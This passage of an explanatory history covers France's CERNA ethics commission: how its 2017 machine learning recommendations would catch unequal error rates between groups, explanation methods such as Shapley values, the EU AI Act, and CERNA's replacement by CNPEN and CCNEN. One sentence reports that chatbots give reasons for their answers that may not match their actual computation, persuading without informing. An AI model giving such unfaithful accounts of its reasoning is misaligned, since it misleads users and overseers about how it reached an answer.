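If the team reports only the overall error rate of 6.5%, nobody will know that the program is wrong four times as often about people in the smaller group. The team also has little reason to look for this difference. Halving the smaller group's error rate would lower the overall rate to 5.5%, but cutting the larger group's from 5% to 4% would lower it almost as much, to 5.6%, while widening the gap between the groups.

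DON-1 is the recommendation most likely to expose the problem, if the trainer takes "bias" to include unequal errors and tests each group separately. DON-2 might not help, because if the smaller group makes up a tenth of the population, the data already mirror the population's diversity. Deliberation under CON-2 could expose the problem, because someone from the smaller group may ask how well the program does for people like them. An evaluation protocol under EXP-3 could also expose it, if the protocol required results by group.

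DON-3 could make matters worse if a team follows it literally and deletes the group variable, because the team can then no longer calculate the 20%. The team would do better to keep the variable in a separate file that the model cannot access, and use it only for testing.

The human check in DEC-1 would probably miss the gap as well. In a random sample of 50 records, a reviewer would expect about two errors among 45 people from the larger group and one among five from the smaller, too few to suggest a pattern. Explanations of individual decisions (DEC-2) do not reveal error rates either. RES-2 covers only limits the designer knows about, so a team that never measured the gap would not have to declare it.

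Even when the team calculates an error rate for each group, the rates can hide a difference between groups because they combine false alarms and missed cases. Balagué, citing earlier work on the ethics of algorithms, noted that doctors tend to prefer false alarms and scientists tend to prefer missed cases, so setting the balance between the two is a value judgment. The team should therefore report both kinds of error for each group.

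In her course *Éthique et données*, Fort (2023) recommends CERNA's report but warns that checklists create an illusion of completeness. She advises teams to begin the discussion without a list, use one as a supplement, and keep thinking after they have ticked every box.

### Explaining models in 2026

When CNRS News asked about opaque systems, Chatila pointed to research on explaining them. Another researcher, Sébastien Konieczny, objected that neural networks are only calculations and said he could not see how anyone would derive concepts from them. Researchers have since developed methods that try to do this. Jourdan (2025) includes concept-based methods among the main families of explanation techniques. Some start from concepts that people have labeled, while others look for concepts without labels.

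Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a result, for instance by altering one part and checking whether the output changes. Counterfactual methods search for a change in the input that would have reversed the decision, such as a slightly higher income. This may be the most useful kind of explanation for someone refused a loan.

One attribution method uses Shapley values, which divide a result among the inputs. Suppose a program gives an applicant a score of 50 with no inputs, 60 with income alone, 50 with postcode alone, and 80 with both. If income is added first, it adds 10 points and the postcode adds 20. If the postcode is added first, it adds nothing and income adds 30. Averaging the two orders gives 20 points to income and 10 to the postcode.

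These numbers add up to the full 30 points, but they depend on a convention for dividing an effect that the two inputs produce only together. Researchers also cannot tell from them whether the postcode is standing in for ethnicity. They should describe both limits under EXP-2.

Explanation has advanced a good deal since 2017, but researchers still cannot fully account for how a large model arrives at its output. Chatbots readily give reasons for their answers, but those reasons are also generated text and may not match the computation behind the answer, so they can persuade people without informing them. Accountability also faces legal and organizational barriers, which Aegerter (2026) listed alongside the computing ones in a talk for a hackathon at the French National Assembly. The talk also raised the risk that platforms will not act honestly when someone evaluates their AI systems.

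### What the EU AI Act makes binding

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns several of CERNA's requests into legal duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The closest matches are these:

| CERNA, 2017 | AI Act, 2024 text |
|---|---|
| DON-1, DON-2 (quality and diversity of data) | Article 10: representative data, examined for bias |
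| DON-4 (tracing) | Article 12: automatic logs, mainly of the system in use |
| EXP-1, RES-2 (documentation) | Articles 11 and 13: technical documentation and instructions for use |
| DEC-1 (human decisions) | Article 14: human oversight, including awareness of over-reliance |
| DEC-2 (explanation to those concerned) | Article 86: a right to an explanation of certain decisions, owed by the organization that uses the system |

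The Act is much more specific about documentation. Hub France IA's *Gouvernance des données* (2025) lists what companies must prepare, including a description of the training, validation and test data, with their origin and main characteristics. It also notes that the Act never defines "dataset". The technical documentation must state the system's accuracy for the specific groups it is meant for, as well as overall, which would reveal the 20% in the illustration.

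The Act also handles sensitive variables better than DON-3 does. Article 10 allows developers of high-risk systems, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they need it to detect and correct bias. The Act does less on consent than CERNA wanted, since it gives users no general right to switch off a system's learning.

In the 2024 text, most duties for high-risk systems apply from August 2, 2026, and those for AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, apply from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, so a team has to confirm which date now applies to its type of system.

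Many of CERNA's original readers fall outside these rules. The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and most research and testing done before a product reaches the market. A university laboratory that uses its model only for in-house research must still obey data protection law, but the Act does not require it to measure errors by group.

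## CERNA in the national AI debate and its replacement by CNPEN

CERNA was writing its machine learning report just as French politicians took an interest in artificial intelligence. Between March 2017 and March 2018, a parliamentary office, the data protection authority CNIL and a government mission each published a report on AI. CERNA and its members contributed to this work, though much of what the members said was their own opinion, not CERNA's. CERNA also campaigned for a committee with a broader remit than its own.

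### The parliamentary report of March 2017

OPECST, the office that advises both houses of the French parliament on science and technology, assigned its study of AI to the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot. Before their hearings began, they attended a CERNA seminar on the ethics of AI, held in Arcachon from September 26 to 30, 2016. Several pages of their report, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017), cover CERNA's work.

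Max Dauchet, then CERNA's president, testified on November 24, 2016, that CERNA wanted debates about digital technology to have the same standing in society as debates about health. He also said that CERNA was not visible outside the academic world and could be replaced by another body.

Much of his testimony, though, consisted of what he called personal reflections. He wanted AI platforms in French because people who read English poorly were doubly disadvantaged. He complained that French research bodies encourage interdisciplinary work but ignore it when deciding promotions. He also wanted France to develop a culture of digital risk, like the one industry has for factories, that takes reasonable precautions without frightening people.

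At a public hearing in the Senate on January 19, 2017, three future signatories of the machine learning report spoke about ethics. Only Laurence Devillers presented CERNA's work. She listed the report's six themes and said it would come out in March. Gilles Dowek asked how societies should share wealth once machines do most of the work, and said that the Senate might one day no longer exist. He also saw no hope that people would again be able to explain the results of very long calculations, a more pessimistic view than the one in the report he was about to sign. Serge Abiteboul argued that somebody has to decide what counts as fair before an algorithm can apply it, and that this decision is political and not the computer scientist's to make.

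De Ganay and Gillot wrote that CERNA played a major role in French thinking about AI ethics, and summarized the recommendations of both its reports. They seem to have had an early version of the second report. Their list has 17 items, and the only one on consent is about storing traces of personal data. The list omits the option to use a system with its learning switched off, which became CON-1. They found CERNA's advice more practical than the Asilomar principles, from an American conference on beneficial AI, or the work of the IEEE, the international engineers' association. They attributed this to CERNA's focus on technical questions, while the other two texts covered matters such as investment, defense and the race between laboratories.

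CERNA's influence on the two parliamentarians' 15 proposals is harder to establish. They wanted systems to keep logs so that people could trace malfunctions, and a charter limiting the imitation of living beings. CERNA had asked for tracing and for caution about imitation since 2014, but so had others, and the parliamentarians cited the IEEE's work in the same passage. In their third proposal, on teaching AI ethics to students in the field, they named CERNA and suggested it could help.

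The fourth proposal, which mattered most for CERNA's future, was to create a national institute for the ethics of AI and robotics. The institute would lead public debate, coordinate research and make proposals to the authorities, and companies could pay part of its cost. De Ganay and Gillot noted that Dauchet and Devillers had themselves raised the idea of a national ethics committee for AI.

### The CNIL debate and the Academy of Sciences

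Dauchet told the parliamentarians that CERNA had already campaigned actively for the Digital Republic law of October 7, 2016 to create a body for digital technology comparable to CCNE in the life sciences. The law instead made CNIL responsible for organizing reflection on the ethical and social questions raised by digital technology. Dauchet argued that this should strengthen CERNA as the coordinator of the research world in the wider debate, but admitted that CERNA's role now had to be redefined. De Ganay and Gillot thought CERNA and CNIL complemented each other and suggested formalizing the arrangement.

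CNIL's president, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, opened the debate on January 23, 2017. According to CNIL's *Événement de lancement du cycle de débats publics sur les enjeux éthiques* (2017), she chose algorithms because they affect people every day in every sector, and because they hold promise but also frighten the French. CNIL's *Algorithms and artificial intelligence* reports about 3,000 participants in 45 events, run by 60 partners that included trade unions, companies and think tanks. CERNA was one of the bodies that organized events with CNIL.

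The Academy of Sciences held a two-hour debate on May 23, 2017, in the middle of this program. CERNA played an unusually large part in it. Dauchet organized the event with the mathematician Stéphane Mallat and helped open it as CERNA's president. Three of the four main speakers, all but the historian Milad Doueihi, signed the machine learning report.

The organizers argued that ethical demands give researchers new problems to solve and need not hold them back. In the abstracts that the Académie des sciences printed, Dowek gave the example of privacy, which had led to much research on anonymizing data. Plans for electronic voting had likewise led researchers to design voting protocols and study their limits. Abiteboul wanted techniques for checking whether a recommendation system serves its user or some hidden purpose. Devillers asked how to evaluate a system that learns by itself, and whether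 such systems should be audited. The abstracts were the speakers' own, and the debate did not lead to a CERNA opinion.

CNIL released its report on December 15, 2017. It proposed two founding principles, fairness and continued vigilance, and made six recommendations, including making algorithmic systems easier to understand and setting up a national platform to audit them. These two recommendations are close to what CERNA wanted, since it had asked for explainable results and supported Inria's TransAlgo platform. But 60 partners contributed, so nobody can reliably separate CERNA's influence from that of the others.

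### The Villani report

The Prime Minister had meanwhile asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, to examine France's strategy on AI. CNIL's *How can humans keep the upper hand?* (2017) records that Villani was present when CNIL presented its findings, which informed his work. CERNA probably influenced his report mostly through these findings and through members who had been arguing for a national committee since 2016.

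The report, which AI for Humanity published in March 2018, proposed an ethics committee for digital technology and AI. The committee's independent opinions could clarify the technological choices of researchers and companies. It would also advise the state on its own choices, such as how to use AI for surveillance and what position France should take on autonomous weapons. Villani's model for the first task was a German commission on driverless cars, whose recommendations could guide the cars' programmers.

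CERNA could do only part of this. Its writing on armed robots was addressed to the researchers who build them, and ministers did not have to ask for its opinion.

### The report on digital sovereignty

CERNA's next report shows how hard it had become to stay within research. A group that included Jean-Gabriel Ganascia produced the 38-page *La souveraineté à l'ère du numérique* ("Sovereignty in the digital age"). Institut Sapiens' *D'un modèle de pensée à un modèle* (2020) dates it to May 27, 2018, while the chair of a Senate inquiry said it was published in October 2018. The inquiry questioned three CERNA members about the report on June 4, 2019, and *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur la souveraineté numérique* (Longuet, 2019) printed their answers.

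Ganascia explained that CERNA had felt obliged to take up digital sovereignty because the Digital Republic law envisaged a commissioner's office for it under the Prime Minister. Some of its supporters wanted a French operating system. Ganascia thought this would be counterproductive because few people would use it, the state could hardly forbid Apple computers, and other programs on the same machine could still pass information abroad.

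The report took a wider view of sovereignty than the usual one, in which a state defends its territory against other states. CERNA argued that large technology companies now claim a sovereignty of their own, because they draw maps, verify people's identity and may issue money, all of which states used to do. CERNA also wrote about the sovereignty of scientists and individuals. Éric Germain, a CERNA member who worked for the armed forces ministry but spoke for himself, said the report suggested rebuilding national sovereignty from below, by educating each citizen.

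A scientific community that depends on a publisher in one country can suddenly lose control of its own procedures. Claude Kirchner, who had succeeded Dauchet, gave the senators a recent example of this problem of scientific sovereignty. A few days earlier the IEEE, which also publishes journals, had announced that employees of the Chinese company Huawei could no longer review papers for it because of American trade restrictions. The ban applied even though reviewers take part as individual scientists. Researchers protested over the weekend, and the IEEE reversed the decision on Monday.

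Kirchner also described a technical alternative to a national computer system. With homomorphic encryption, a hospital could encrypt its patients' ages and cholesterol levels and send only the encrypted values to a foreign company. The company would calculate with them without being able to read them, and return an encrypted result that only the hospital could decrypt. He said that this already worked for simple operations such as multiplication, but that it needed a lot of computing power and that more complicated functions required further research.

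The senators asked what the report had achieved. Kirchner replied that CCNE had used it in its work on big data and that various bodies had taken up its suggestions, but he did not name a change in law or policy. He explained that CERNA had made recommendations only about research, such as making data available to scientists, because its role did not extend further. It offered only "suggestions" on everything else, including the questions that most concerned the senators, such as the power of the large platforms.

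### Whether ethics should stay close to researchers

At the same hearing, Kirchner asked for a committee like CCNE for digital technology and AI. He said that CERNA was the only French body that considered the ethics of digital technology, and that it dealt with research, so nobody was responsible for uses and innovations. CCNE could not fill the gap because the law confined it to the life sciences and health. Kirchner was a little unfair to CNIL, whose new mission did cover uses, but CNIL's main job is to enforce data protection law, and it had carried out the mission by running a debate.

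The boundary between research and use was a problem because, as Dauchet had pointed out, digital research reaches the public very quickly. A commission that considers only research therefore misses most of the consequences. If Abiteboul was right that choosing a definition of fairness is a political act, a commission of researchers and academics can explain the options but has no mandate to choose for everyone else.

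De Ganay and Gillot described six studies, published in *Science*, on what a driverless car should do when it can save several people only by sacrificing its passenger. Participants largely agreed that the sacrifice was more moral, but when they thought about actual cars, many were tempted by one that would protect its passengers no matter what. CERNA's recommendation to consult potential users would not settle this, because the same people answer differently as citizens and as customers. A manufacturer whose cars would sacrifice a passenger to save more people might lose sales to one whose cars would not. Only a rule that applies to every manufacturer would remove the conflict, and researchers cannot make such a rule.

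There were serious arguments on the other side. De Ganay and Gillot proposed their national institute while admitting they were not sure that ethical reflection on AI should be separate from AI research. They were sure only that non-specialists should also take part. The Academy debate gave a reason for their hesitation. An outsider can demand that a system be fair or private, but it usually takes a researcher to see that the demand is impossible as stated, or that a new technique would make it possible. A national committee of generalists could therefore easily ask for things nobody can build.

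Dauchet thought the consultation on nanotechnology held by France's national commission for public debate had collapsed into unscientific claims and counterclaims, and he wanted universities to host the debate on AI. He also warned that fear had harmed French research, citing the fall in France's share of scientific publications on nanotechnology from 6% in 2007 to 4% in 2016.

His figures do not support the warning. Over roughly the same period, China's share rose from 11% to 47%, so the share of all other countries fell from 89% to 53%. French researchers did slightly better than the rest of the world outside China, as their share of publications from outside China rose from about 6.7% to about 7.5%. The consultation had no visible effect on their output. His complaint about the quality of the debate may still be right.

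In practice the two sides were not far apart, since CERNA's leaders wanted a national committee and expected researchers to sit on it. But they stood to lose a body that gave laboratories detailed guidance. A national committee that had to advise ministers would have less time for practical questions, such as how a doctoral student should document a robot.

### The handover to CNPEN

In July 2019, about a month after the Senate hearing, Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked the president of CCNE, Jean-François Delfraissy, to set up a pilot committee for digital ethics. The committee, CNPEN, started work in December 2019 under the auspices of CCNE. Its director was Kirchner, who chaired CERNA and was also a member of CCNE.

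CNPEN had 27 members. At least nine came from CERNA: Kirchner, Ganascia, Germain, Devillers, Dowek, Raja Chatila, Christine Froidevaux, Alexei Grinbaum and Catherine Tessier. The others included doctors, lawyers, a member of parliament and, unlike CERNA in 2014, people from companies. Villani and the parliamentarians had wanted this mixture, and the members from CERNA gave the committee a core of researchers who already knew each other.

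The Prime Minister's first three referrals concerned chatbots, automated vehicles, and medical diagnosis with AI. Like CERNA, CNPEN could also take up subjects itself, and in spring 2020 it published reflections on the use of digital tools during the Covid-19 epidemic. The main change was that the head of the government, rather than research bodies, asked the questions and was expected to act on the answers. Unlike CERNA, CNPEN could also make recommendations about uses.

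CERNA's end date is unclear. It was still active in June 2019, when Kirchner told the senators that he had chaired it since January 1 of that year. His term apparently ran into 2020, so the commission may have officially existed for a short time after CNPEN began. It is unclear whether Allistene formally dissolved it or let it lapse once CNPEN had taken over its subject and many of its members.

### The opinion on automated vehicles

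CNPEN's opinion on automated vehicles, adopted in April 2021, illustrates the change. CERNA's 2014 recommendations already applied to driverless cars, but they addressed the cars' designers.

The Prime Minister had asked about vehicles on public roads, where pedestrians and other drivers would encounter them without having consented to it. An answer had to cover what the state should permit and who would be responsible after an accident, so CNPEN wrote for public authorities and manufacturers as well as researchers. Villani had also cited the German commission as an example to follow on this subject.

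CNPEN kept some of CERNA's habits. It preferred to speak of vehicles "with automated driving" rather than autonomous vehicles, because such vehicles follow rules that people have given them. CERNA had asked researchers in 2017 to take similar care with the word "autonomous".

### A permanent committee

CNPEN was a pilot, and the government took more than four years to replace it with a permanent committee. A decree of May 2024 created the *Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique* (CCNEN), named on the model of CCNE, the committee for the life sciences. CCNEN is separate from CCNE, so digital ethics now has its own institution, as Dauchet had requested in 2016. The head of state did not appoint a president until 2025, choosing Kirchner, who has therefore led CERNA, CNPEN and CCNEN.
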